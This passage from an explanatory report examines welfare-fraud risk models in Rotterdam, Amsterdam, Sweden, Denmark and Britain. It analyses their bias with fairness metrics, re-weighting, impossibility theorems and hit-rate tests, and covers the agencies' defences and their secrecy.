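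The most reliable remedy is to choose some people at random and learn from their cases. Rotterdam planned to do this for the model's successor. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Data Protection Impact Assessment (DPIA) Rapportage* (2023), the new model would learn only from re-examinations of people invited at random over the previous five years, to keep out any bias from earlier selection methods. The city argued that such a model would "by definition" beat random selection, but a model can learn from random cases and still find no pattern that holds for new people. The city set a modest standard of at least a 1 per cent improvement on random selection.

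Random cases don't remove the other sources of bias, so the city also planned to drop any input with a correlation of 0.3 or more with a protected characteristic. This rule would miss inputs that are weak clues individually but usually reveal someone's group when combined. In the earlier example of a hundred such inputs, each has a correlation of only about 0.1 with group membership. The city also planned a check better suited to this problem, which required the people selected to match the whole recipient population. For example, if 40 per cent of recipients were women, 40 per cent of those selected should be women too.

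Random checks remain useful after a model is in use. El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023), members of a committee convened by the Dutch non-profit Algorithm Audit, advised cities in *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering* to keep drawing random samples alongside scores and expert-written profiles. The samples would show whether the score was unfair to some group, and would stop cities from looking for violations only where they had found them before. Random checks do take staff time that could have gone to investigating higher-scoring people.

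### Changing one trait at a time

Rotterdam gave Lighthouse Reports the model file but refused to release the training data, citing privacy. The city sent charts of each input instead, and the code behind the charts turned out to contain the real training records, without names or labels. The journalists could therefore run the model on the records used to train it.

They made two copies of the data, set everyone's sex to male in one and female in the other, and scored both. They compared how many people in each copy scored above the cutoff for the top tenth in the original data. Since nothing else differed, any gap came from how the model used sex. They did the same for the other inputs, changing several together where one depended on another. They also compared the scores of the real men and women, which also reflect the other differences between the two groups.

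People were 2.22 times as likely to pass the threshold with every measure of Dutch proficiency set to poor as with every measure set to good. Language is the model's clearest proxy for ethnicity, though an imperfect one. Recipients recorded as Turkish speakers were under-represented among the high scores.

Parenthood shows why both comparisons are useful. Parents' share of the real high scorers was almost 1.7 times their share of the data. But when the journalists gave everyone one child and changed nothing else, over-representation fell to a factor of 1.09. Most of the gap therefore came from other things that go with being a parent, such as having been in a relationship. For sex, by contrast, other differences between women and men partly hid the effect. When only sex changed, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to pass the threshold, and average scores differed by about 0.02, compared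 with 0.01 between the real women and men.

The journalists then combined traits that each had a modest effect on the score. They gave everyone the traits of a migrant mother in one copy of the data and those of a single Dutch man in another. Over 26 per cent of the migrant mothers passed the threshold, making them more than five times as likely to do so as the single Dutch men. The journalists chose these traits partly because each was already known to raise scores, so the fivefold gap applies to an extreme pair of profiles, not to migrants or mothers in general.

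These tests show how a trait affected the model's scores, but not whether that effect was justified. The city withheld the labels, so Lighthouse Reports could not calculate false positive rates for men and women, or check whether people with the same score had broken rules equally often. Parents, for example, may have more errors in their files, since they have more changes to report. Some of the artificial people were also implausible, such as a recipient over 60 with a small child. Results from a second, synthetic dataset were mostly similar.

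### The city's reply and the end of the model

Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had produced similar results. It had changed the inputs four times and concluded that the model could never be entirely free of bias, or of the appearance of it. It agreed that the language inputs were an unacceptable proxy for migrant background, but noted that some residents born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy.

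It defended other parts of the system. The score decided only whom to invite, and Gemeente Rotterdam says that the official who carried out a re-examination didn't know how the person had been selected. If so, a high score could not have confirmed itself by making investigators more suspicious. El Aazani and colleagues accept that a re-examination is not formally an accusation, but point out that recipients can experience the invitation as one. They would allow more profiling if the purpose were to help. For instance, low literacy could be used to identify people who need help with their forms, but the committee would not allow it as a reason for a strict check.

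The city also maintained that the model worked. From 2018 to 2021, re-examinations based on the score led to more terminated benefits and repayment demands than random or themed ones. According to internal documents, the model was 50 per cent more accurate than random selection. If random checks of 100 people find violations by 21, checks based on the score would find violations by about 32, and the other 68 people would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist at the company Hugging Face, looked at the model's performance curve and called it "essentially random guessing". Her description is a little harsh if the city's figures are right, but the improvement was small for a system that used 315 facts about each person.

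The city suspended the model in 2021. The audit office had warned that low literacy could act as a proxy, and the city's own assessments had found bias that it could not remove. Work on the successor began late that year and had stopped by the summer of 2023. The Municipality of Rotterdam states in the national register of algorithms that it is currently impossible to develop an algorithm that fits its policy.

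### Sweden and Denmark

In Sweden, Lighthouse Reports obtained the results of investigations but not the model, the opposite of its difficulty in the Netherlands and France. The data covered 6,129 checks in 2017 on parents who had claimed an allowance for looking after a sick child. Of these checks, 1,047 were random and 5,082 came from a risk score. In the random checks, women made no more mistakes than men, yet the score selected women more than 1.5 times as often. Among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were an estimated 2.4 times as likely to be checked as those with a Swedish background, although checks on the foreign-background group were also 1.2 times as likely to find a mistake. The Swedish Social Insurance Agency replied that being wrongly selected is no disadvantage, because a human investigator makes the final decision. The evidence from Denmark is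 weaker. In *How We Did It*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, Amnesty International describes two Danish scores. "Really Single" uses unusual living arrangements to predict whether claimants are really single, and "Model Abroad" rates claimants' ties to countries outside the European Economic Area. The welfare agency refused to release the full code and data, and said that it held no demographic data and overwrote its records of high-risk cases. Amnesty therefore bases its charge of discrimination, parts of which the authorities dispute, on the scores' inputs and on interviews rather than on a measured gap between groups.

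## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare check

In 2019, while Rotterdam was retraining its fraud score every year, Amsterdam began work on Smart Check, a model it hoped would be fair from the start. The city tested the model for bias, corrected what it found, tried the new version on real applicants and abandoned the project in late 2023. It also released several versions of the model and ran journalists' tests on its confidential data. As a result, outsiders know how often Smart Check was wrong about different groups, which nobody could work out for Rotterdam.

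### What the city wanted

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker reads the application and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to figures from a city policy adviser in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over choosing which applications to pass on. Staff would still investigate and make the final decision.

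The city wanted fewer investigations, with a larger share of them ending in rejection, and no bias against vulnerable groups. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes the aim as keeping people out of debt, since anyone who receives too much has to pay it back. In one document, the city projected that the model would spare up to 125 people from debt collection and save €2.4 million a year.

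The model used 15 inputs. According to *Researchworthiness*, Smart Check's entry in the city's public Algorithm Register, they covered home address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income. The city left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid proxy features such as postcode. It chose an explainable boosting machine, which scores each input separately and adds up the scores, so staff can see how much each input contributed. But *Hoe ‘algoprudentie’ kan bijdragen aan een verantwoorde inzet van machine learning-algoritmes* (Meuwese, Parie and Voogt, 2024) points out that the city could still explain only in statistical terms why a given income earns a given score, which would mean little to most applicants. The model flagged every application that scored above 0.56.

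The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled "investigation-worthy" or not. This label was a proxy target for an incorrect application, and the city admitted that it left room for subjective interpretation. One official might find an unexplained bank transfer suspicious while another would ignore it. The labels were also selective, as in Rotterdam. More than half of the training cases were marked investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7 per cent of beneficiaries, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

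### The first test

In May 2022 the city's analysts ran the model on applications from the previous year. Staff then re-examined the flagged applications, with no consequences for the applicants. To judge fairness, the city used the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group who were wrongly flagged. It reasoned that a pointless investigation is a burden that every group should bear equally.

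By this measure the model was 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than Dutch nationals. It was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14 per cent more likely to wrongly flag men than women. These disparities appeared even though the model's inputs did not include nationality or gender.

The city also ran the test on its caseworkers' decisions, which agencies rarely do before introducing a model. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, so the model had not simply copied their current habits.

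### How re-weighting works

The analysts tried to remove the bias by re-weighting the training data, a technique that the computer scientists Kamiran and Calders helped develop. Re-weighting leaves every label and input unchanged but makes some cases count more than others. Fitting a model normally means choosing the settings that minimize the total error over all past cases. After re-weighting, the analyst minimizes Σ wᵢ × errorᵢ, where wᵢ is the weight of case i.

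In the standard version, which the software company Holistic AI sets out in its documentation, the weight for someone in group s with label c is

w(s, c) = P(s) × P(c) / P(s, c).

The top of the fraction is how common that combination of group and label would be if the two were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. Suppose a city has 2,000 past cases, half of them from people with a Western nationality. Staff marked 400 of the Western cases and 600 of the non-Western cases as worth investigating.

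| Nationality and label | Actual cases | Cases if unrelated | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, investigation-worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |
| Western, not investigation-worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 600 | 500 | 0.83 |
| Non-Western, not investigation-worthy | 400 | 500 | 1.25 |

With these weights, investigation-worthy cases make up half of each group's total weight. An input that only reveals nationality is then much less useful to the model. Amsterdam's weights went in the same directions as those in the table. They had a different purpose from the inverse-probability weights discussed for Rotterdam, which are meant to correct for who was checked.

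Re-weighting doesn't directly equalize any error rate, so the analysts had to test whether it had worked. It seemed to have. Western and non-Western applicants now had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20 per cent more accurate than caseworkers. But the city had corrected only for nationality. Full-time parents had already been more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and Lighthouse Reports found that re-weighting widened that gap.

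Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned officials that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain districts. Such biases are hard to detect because smaller subgroups have fewer cases to test.

### The live pilot

From June to August 2023, the model screened nearly 1,600 real applications, though the city's register entry gives the pilot's dates as April to July. It flagged more people than caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

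Lighthouse Reports suggests that the model flagged too many people because its threshold was too low, as cases that merited investigation were much more common in the training data than among real applicants, and that the city could have fixed this by raising the threshold. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance. If half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the men, it would have wrongly flagged about 98 women and 80 men, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in six. If it wrongly flagged 20 per cent of the men, chance alone would produce the corresponding gap only about one time in thirty.

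Rutger Groot Wassink, who was responsible for social affairs in the city government, told the council in late November 2023 that the pilot was over. The city later estimated that it had spent about €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

### Four measures of the same model

Lighthouse Reports published four measures for the first model, before re-weighting. The last two rows of the table are calculated from them. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of applicants worth investigating whom the model flagged.

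| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False positive share | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate (FPR) | 25.86% | 43.88% |
| False discovery rate (FDR) | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| Base rate, p | 47.0% | 59.7% |
| True positive rate (TPR) | 44.4% | 59.2% |

The first three measures suggest a bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests the opposite, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong.

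The share of applicants wrongly flagged equals the false positive rate × (1 − p), where p is the base rate. For Dutch applicants, 1 − p is therefore 13.70/25.86, or 53.0 per cent, so the base rate is 47.0 per cent. Subtracting the wrong flags from all flags leaves 20.88 per cent of Dutch applicants correctly flagged, which gives a true positive rate of 20.88/47.0, or 44.4 per cent.

The published method doesn't state which data these figures come from. The city had shared results for the training and test data, the first test and the pilot. The training and test data seem the more likely source, because more than half of those cases were investigation-worthy, which fits base rates of 47 and 60 per cent. Those rates look far too high for ordinary applications. Some doubt remains because 17.68 is 1.29 times 13.70, which matches the 30 per cent gap reported for the first test. The second decimal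 place means little, since the city also failed to reproduce its original split between training and test cases when it reran its analysis.

The table shows a weakness in the city's chosen measure, the false positive share. This share was 29 per cent higher for non-Dutch applicants than for Dutch applicants, but among people whose applications did not warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70 per cent more likely to be flagged. The false positive share understates the gap because it divides by the whole group, including people whose applications did warrant investigation. Even if the city had brought the non-Dutch share down to 13.70 per cent, the false positive rate would have been 34 per cent for non-Dutch applicants and 26 per cent for Dutch applicants.

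### When the measures must conflict

The same disagreement had arisen over COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) found that in one Florida county the score wrongly labelled black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high score meant about the same chance of rearrest for both races. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that a score with this property produces unequal error rates when the two groups are rearrested at different rates. In the data, 51 per cent of black defendants were rearrested, compared with 39 per cent of white defendants.

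Her argument rests on an identity that holds for any way of flagging people. In a group with base rate p, wrong flags make up FPR × (1 − p) of the group and correct flags TPR × p. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also FDR/(1 − FDR). Setting the two ratios equal and rearranging gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × FDR/(1 − FDR) × TPR.

For Amsterdam's Dutch applicants this comes to 0.89 × 0.66 × 0.44, or about 0.26, as in the table.

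If two groups have different base rates but the same false discovery rate, they can't also share both a false positive rate and a true positive rate. The only exceptions are extreme cases, such as a model that never flags anyone wrongly. In principle, an agency can still equalize any two of the three measures.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They asked for calibration within each group, the same average score x for everyone in the negative class (people without the predicted property), and the same average score y for everyone in the positive class. A calibrated score has a group average equal to the group's base rate, so

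p = p × y + (1 − p) × x, and therefore p × (1 − y) = (1 − p) × x.

This can hold at two different base rates only if x is 0 and y is 1, which means perfect prediction. The three conditions are therefore compatible only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues also showed that a score can nearly meet all three only if one of those two cases nearly holds.

The gap in false discovery rates grew after Amsterdam re-weighted its data, but no theorem required it to. Popular accounts often claim more than has been proved. Lighthouse Reports, for example, calls it mathematically guaranteed that, when base rates differ, reducing bias in the false positive rate will increase bias in the false discovery rate, in statistical parity, or in both.

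Amsterdam's figures provide a counterexample. Suppose the city had left its treatment of Dutch applicants unchanged and flagged only 26.3 per cent of non-Dutch applicants, and 39.6 per cent of those flags had been wrong. The false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be 25.9 per cent. The two groups would have equal false positive rates and equal false discovery rates, and the gap in flagging rates would shrink from 18 percentage points to 8. Even the gap in false positive shares would narrow slightly.

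The model would then be much less useful. It would catch 26.6 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that merit investigation, down from 59.2 per cent and barely more than the 26.3 per cent caught by picking the same number at random. The city would also have to apply different rules to people because of their nationality. No agency would want this model, but it shows that agencies can still choose, within the mathematical limits, which differences to accept and what to give up for them.

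The identity also helps to explain why the pilot flagged so many applications. If the error rates for Dutch applicants stayed the same but only 7 per cent of applications deserved investigation, the false discovery rate would rise from 40 to 89 per cent.

### Equal error rates on doubtful labels

All of these measures depend on the labels being correct, but Amsterdam's labels were officials' opinions. Sennay Ghebreab, who directs an AI laboratory at the University of Amsterdam that the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn to predict more fraud in that group. Those mistakes would also distort the fairness test, much as the lenient caseworkers' labels did in the invented benefits office.

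*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that a model can have equal error rates on the recorded labels and still treat two groups unequally if the labels are wrong more often in one group. If labels are wrong equally often in both groups, a model with equal error rates on the recorded labels also has equal true positive rates on the correct ones.

Analysts can at least calculate how much a given amount of label bias would change their findings. Fogliato, G'Sell and Chouldechova (2020), in *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels*, did this for COMPAS, which predicts rearrest because nobody records all reoffending. They assumed that white defendants had reoffended as often as black defendants, and that another 12 per cent of white defendants had done so without being caught. The racial gaps in error rates grew under most assumptions about which white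 defendants had escaped arrest, even though the assumed reoffending rates were equal.

A similar calculation is possible for Smart Check. Suppose non-Dutch applications really deserved investigation only as often as Dutch ones, 47 per cent of the time, and the other 12.7 percentage points of the non-Dutch base rate were mistakes by officials. The true false positive rate for non-Dutch applicants would then be between 33 per cent, if the model had flagged none of the people with mistaken labels, and 57 per cent, if it had flagged all of them. That whole range is above the Dutch rate of 26 per cent, assuming the Dutch labels were correct. Their false discovery rate would also lie between 33 and 57 per cent, so the finding that flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants could reverse.

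Whether re-weighting made the model more accurate also depends on why non-Western applicants were labelled investigation-worthy more often. If the reason was prejudice, the new weights brought the model's predictions closer to the truth, but if their applications really contained more errors, the weights made the model miss some of them. The city could have learned more by asking several officials to judge the same random sample of files with nationality hidden.

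### Whether the city should have tried

Paul de Koning, the consultant who managed the pilot, thought the earlier results had justified running it. Afterwards he accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate, but he and others on the team wanted about 12 more months to test and improve it. A longer trial would at least have helped to show whether the reversal was due to chance, though any mistakes would have harmed real applicants.

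The Participation Council, a 15-member committee that includes welfare recipients and their advocates, had opposed the project almost from the start. City staff presented their plan to the council in the autumn of 2021 and, in response to its criticism, reduced the number of inputs and removed age. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project. It argued that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate when only about 3 per cent of applications were fraudulent. That figure was only partly relevant, since Smart Check was meant to find errors as well as fraud. The council also doubted that the model would benefit the people it screened, and the pilot led to more investigations of them instead of fewer.

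De Zwart made a more basic objection, that the city had followed all the usual advice on responsible AI and still built something "fundamentally a bad idea", because it judged people by data about the past behaviour of others. He suggested an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied. Meuwese and colleagues are less opposed to models like the city's, and considered Amsterdam's work more careful than Rotterdam's. But they found no explanation of why the city needed machine learning, or why it had not considered simple written rules, which are easier to explain.

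Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI systems to a higher standard than human staff. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, made a similar point about the decision to stop using it. That decision returned applicants to caseworkers, whom the city's own test had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. The pilot could not show whether the model or the caseworkers were worse, because the model had replaced the caseworkers' screening and the city had nothing to compare it with. Amsterdam promised a report on bias in its caseworkers' decisions, but by June 2025 it had postponed the report several times.

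## Britain's Universal Credit advances model: staff decisions as the measure of fraud

Since May 2022, Britain's Department for Work and Pensions has used a model to score requests for advances on Universal Credit. As with the model Amsterdam abandoned, its labels are officials' opinions. New claimants who can't cover their bills while waiting for their first payment can ask for up to the whole amount early and repay it later. The department paid 1.4 million advances, worth £0.8 billion, in the year to March 2025.

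In the first year and a half of online applications for advances, the department received a suspected 100,000 fraudulent requests worth between £98 million and £147 million (Trendall, 2026, *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*). Before the model and other data checks were introduced, staff met every applicant face to face.

### From request to refusal

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's register of algorithmic tools, describes a classifier that uses details of a claim to estimate the probability that a request for an advance is fraudulent. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, reports in *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) that age is the only protected characteristic among the inputs, and that it is included because it can affect the size of the advance.

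If the score passes a threshold, the department pauses the payment and refers the request to a caseworker. The claimant has to send more evidence, and the caseworker then approves or refuses the advance. Caseworkers don't see the score or know that the model chose the case. Their queue also includes a control group of randomly chosen requests that the model rated low-risk, so a high score can't by itself make them suspicious.

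The department describes the model's target only as "based on historic Advances outcome data". The National Audit Office says the outcomes of caseworkers' reviews are fed back into the algorithm to improve it, so staff decisions make up at least part of the training target. They are also the only test of whether a referral was correct, because the department counts it as correct when a member of staff refuses the payment.

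A caseworker's refusal of an advance is a proxy target for fraud. The caseworker could refuse an honest person who can't produce the right document, or pay a fraudster with convincing papers. The test would count the first case as fraud found and the second as a mistaken referral. Refusing an advance doesn't automatically end the person's Universal Credit claim, so the department could check how many of the people it refused later qualified for the benefit. That would give it some evidence about fraud that doesn't come from the same caseworkers.

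### The July 2025 fairness assessment

The Department for Work and Pensions' fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, published in July 2025, compares groups on two measures, each expressed as a ratio to the largest group. The first is the share of requests that the model referred. The second is the share of those referrals that staff refused, often called a hit rate. The department calls these refused referrals "correct referrals". The last column of the table is the product of the two ratios, which is approximately how often a request from each group was both referred and refused, relative to the largest group.

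| Group | Compared with | Referred | Correct, if referred | Referred and refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 2.02 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | 1.38 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 1.16 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 1.62 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | 11.3 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.20 |
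| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Reported an illness | No reported illness | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

The model was 2.8 times as likely to refer a request from someone aged 55 to 65 as from someone aged 35 to 44, but staff refused the older group's referred requests only slightly more than half as often. People aged 66 and over made up only 0.1 per cent of the data, since most people that old can't claim Universal Credit, and the department advises caution about their figures. It also points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances. A refused request that gives the claimant's age as 22 may have come from someone else, so these ratios describe requests and don't show which groups commit more fraud.

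The department considers a group's outcome "good" when its two figures are consistent, which in practice means that both are above 1 or both are below it. It judged the outcomes good for couples, people who reported an illness and claimants under 35. It found inconsistencies for claimants aged 45 and over and for non-UK nationals, and promised to retrain the model.

This rule looks at the direction of the two differences and ignores their size. The 45–54 group fails with 1.35 and 0.86, while couples pass with 0.83 and 0.24, although referrals of couples were correct only about a quarter as often as referrals of single claimants. The department's own statistical annex labels that gap "notable". Some invented numbers show what it could mean. Suppose the model refers 2 per cent of single claimants' requests, and staff refuse a fifth of those. The published ratios then give these results:

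| | Single claimants | Couples |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Referred | 200 | 166 |
| Refused | 40 | 8 |
| Reviewed and then paid | 160 | 158 |

Couples would account for a fifth as many refusals as single claimants but almost as many pointless reviews. If staff refused more than about 21 per cent of the single claimants referred, a couple would be more likely than a single claimant to face a pointless review. The department says it wants referral rates to be consistent with the amount of fraud in each group's requests. If fraud is measured by refusals, that would mean referring couples about a fifth as often as single claimants, instead of 83 per cent as often.

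A model that flagged every fraudulent request and nothing else would also fail the rule. All its referrals would be correct in every group, so a group with twice as much fraud would have ratios of 2.00 and 1.00, which the department would have to treat as inconsistent. Its figures for non-UK nationals are similar, at 2.27 and 0.97, and the 0.97 is statistically indistinguishable from 1. The National Audit Office describes both older claimants and non-UK nationals as over-referred. The hit rates support that description for older claimants but, at least if staff refused the right people, not for non-UK nationals.

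Even with an equal hit rate, non-UK nationals were more than twice as likely as UK nationals to have a legitimate request held up for review.

### What a hit rate can reveal about bias

Economists call a comparison of hit rates an outcome test, and have often used it to study police searches. If officers search one group on weaker evidence than another, their searches of that group should succeed less often. By the same reasoning, the low hit rates for couples and older claimants suggest that the model overstates their risk.

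But a hit rate averages over everyone the model refers, while the threshold affects people close to it. Suppose a model estimates the chance of fraud correctly and refers every request where it is at least 10 per cent. If the referred requests from single claimants mostly have a 50 per cent chance of fraud and those from couples a 12 per cent chance, the hit rates will be about 50 and 12 per cent, even though the model applied the same threshold to both groups.

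Groups can also have equal hit rates despite unequal treatment, which statisticians call the problem of infra-marginality. Suppose an office refers single claimants only when the chance of fraud is at least 50 per cent, and all 100 it refers are exactly at that level. It refers couples from 20 per cent upwards, and gets 50 couples at 20 per cent and 50 at 80 per cent. Staff find fraud in half of each group's referrals, even though the office set a much lower threshold for couples.

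The department could avoid this problem by comparing people with similar scores, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with patients. A simpler check would be to compare each group's hit rate with the threshold. If the model's probabilities are right for every group, each hit rate must be at least as high as the threshold, because every referred request scored above it. If the hit rate for couples were lower than the threshold, that would show that the model overstates their risk, whatever the mix of requests.

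None of these checks accounts for mistakes by staff. Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals, of whom 30 are committing fraud, and 100 non-UK nationals, of whom 20 are. Staff refuse all 50 fraudulent requests, but also refuse 10 honest non-UK nationals who can't quickly produce the required papers. Both groups have a hit rate of 30 per cent. The test shows no difference, although referrals of non-UK nationals were correct only two-thirds as often. If the department trains the next version on these decisions, the model will learn to treat those 10 honest requests as fraud. Hiding the score from caseworkers doesn't prevent this, since they still see the rest of the claim.

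### Three times better than a random sample

The department's main evidence that the model works is that it was 2.9 times "more effective" at finding fraud than a random sample. That figure is the hit rate among referred requests divided by the refusal rate in the control sample. According to the department's annex, that sample combined randomly chosen low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions".

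If this means that half the sample was high-risk, the figure is impossible. Let h be the refusal rate for high-risk requests and l the rate for low-risk ones. The sample's refusal rate would be (h + l)/2, and the ratio would be

h ÷ (h + l)/2 = 2h/(h + l),

which can't exceed 2 even if staff refuse no low-risk requests at all.

A figure of 2.9 would be possible under two other readings. The department may have drawn the same fraction of each kind, say 1 per cent of high-risk requests and 1 per cent of low-risk ones. Or it may have drawn equal numbers and then weighted them to match their shares of all requests. The department didn't explain which in the assessment, and in the register it calls the sample only "stratified". On either reading, the sample provides an estimate of how often staff would refuse if they reviewed every request, which is a sensible comparison.

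It also allows a rough estimate of how much fraud the model misses. By Bayes' rule,

P(referred | staff would refuse) = 2.9 × P(referred).

The department withholds the number of referrals, but its age figures limit how high that number could be. The model can't refer more than 100 per cent of requests from people aged 66 and over. Since it refers those requests 49.24 times as often as requests from people aged 35 to 44, it refers at most 1/49.24, or 2 per cent, of the younger group's requests. That group is the largest, and the model refers requests from every other group under 66 at most 2.80 times as often, so it refers at most about 4 per cent of all requests. It would therefore pick out less than an eighth of the requests that staff would refuse if they looked at every request.

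Many of the people the model refers for review are probably honest. The department estimates fraud and error in advances at between nothing and £60 million in 2024–25, and £60 million is 7.5 per cent of the money paid. Even if staff would refuse 7.5 per cent of all requests, they would refuse only about 22 per cent of those the model refers and pay the rest.

### Savings and costs

The department's most senior civil servant wrote to Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, that the model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years (Schofield, 2025, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*). According to the letter, the saving came from about 7,000 requests that staff refused after a referral. The National Audit Office put the saving at £4.4 million for 2022–23 to 2024–25. It found that the department couldn't estimate the model's cost because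 it couldn't separate that from its other spending on data analysis.

Schofield argued that the department's controls as a whole had indirectly prevented much more fraud. He cited estimated losses of £20 million to £85 million in 2021–22 and up to £60 million in 2024–25. These ranges overlap so much that losses may not have fallen. The estimates are also indirect, because the department has no formal programme of random checks to measure fraud in advances and infers the amount from its wider fraud statistics. If the control sample does represent all requests, the department could already use it to estimate fraud directly.

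Caroline Selman, a researcher at the Public Law Project, a legal charity, told Trendall's sister publication that the small savings raise questions about whether the tool is proportionate. Checks can also deter fraud, so the £5 million in savings may understate the tool's value. But the department hasn't shown how much of any deterrence comes from the model rather than from its other fraud controls.

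### Race, sex and disability

The department could test only age among the nine characteristics that the Equality Act protects. It asks claimants optional questions about the others, and won't analyse a characteristic unless at least 70 per cent of the people concerned have answered. Too few of the people whom the model referred had answered to meet that threshold. People outside the department therefore can't tell from the assessment whether the model treats women and men, or different ethnic groups, alike.

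The department has a statistical reason for its rule, since people who skip the questions may differ from people who answer them. It also warns against using nationality as a proxy for race, or a reported illness as a proxy for disability. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions' Rights at Risk*, a summary of research by a civil liberties group, still treats them as proxies and calls for a halt to any tool with unexplained bias. Amnesty International told the Public Accounts Committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination".

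The department could still assess some bias with incomplete data on applicants' protected characteristics. Elzayn and colleagues estimated a range for the racial gap in US tax audits without any record of taxpayers' race. The department could publish a similar range, or results for the people who did answer its questions, with a warning about those who didn't. It could also ask a random sample of applicants to answer the questions separately from their claims. Each option has drawbacks, but from any of them the department would learn more than it knows now about how its work affects protected groups, which it has a legal duty to consider.

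### The department's defence

The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" of discrimination or unfair treatment. It argues that checking everyone's evidence would burden honest applicants, and that a person always makes the decision. A refused applicant can appeal or ask again. Among requests that the model referred and staff then approved, the median delay was one day, the same as for other fraud checks.

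A median of one day is short, and a typical referral probably does little lasting harm. But the median doesn't show how long the slowest cases take, and people ask for advances because they need money soon. It also leaves out honest people whom staff wrongly refused, because the department counts those refusals as successes. Human review may well correct many of the model's errors, but the department can't show this with statistics that assume its staff are always right. Having two caseworkers independently assess the same requests would at least show how often they disagree.

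### Secrecy and outside checks

The department carried out an earlier fairness analysis in 2024 and kept it secret, saying that publication would make the model less effective against fraud. Ministers had used the same argument about the model's trials. Parallel Parliament's *Universal Credit* reproduces an answer in which the government refused to publish the workings or the results because fraudsters could use them. The Public Accounts Committee asked for the 2024 results in January 2025 and received them in a private briefing that June. The register entry followed in December 2025, with 17 fields, including the model's name, withheld under a freedom-of-information exemption for preventing crime.

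The argument has some force, because a fraudster who knew which details raised a score could change them, and the model would then predict fraud less well. Even the fairness figures could help a fraudster, since they show that requests reporting an illness were referred much less often than others. The department still published those figures and judged that the model could keep running. It is harder to see how a fraudster could exploit the number of training cases or the method used to clean the data, both of which the department withheld. Selman notes that people can challenge a refused freedom-of-information request but have no similar way to challenge a field that a department leaves blank in the register.

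Secrecy also makes it hard to assess reassurances from other public bodies. The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of European citizens living in Britain, looked into whether the model discriminated by nationality and closed its inquiry in August 2026 without further action, according to its *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026). Classified information from the department had assured the IMA that nationality, "or similar", was not a risk factor in the model. The IMA concluded that the citizens it protects were at no increased risk of disadvantage.

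Leaving nationality out of a model doesn't prevent unequal results, as Amsterdam found with Smart Check. The IMA's conclusion is also hard to reconcile with the department's finding that non-UK nationals were 2.27 times as likely to have a request referred. That figure combines Europeans with other foreign nationals, who may be referred at different rates, or the IMA may not regard a short delay as a disadvantage. Outsiders can't check either explanation because the evidence is classified.

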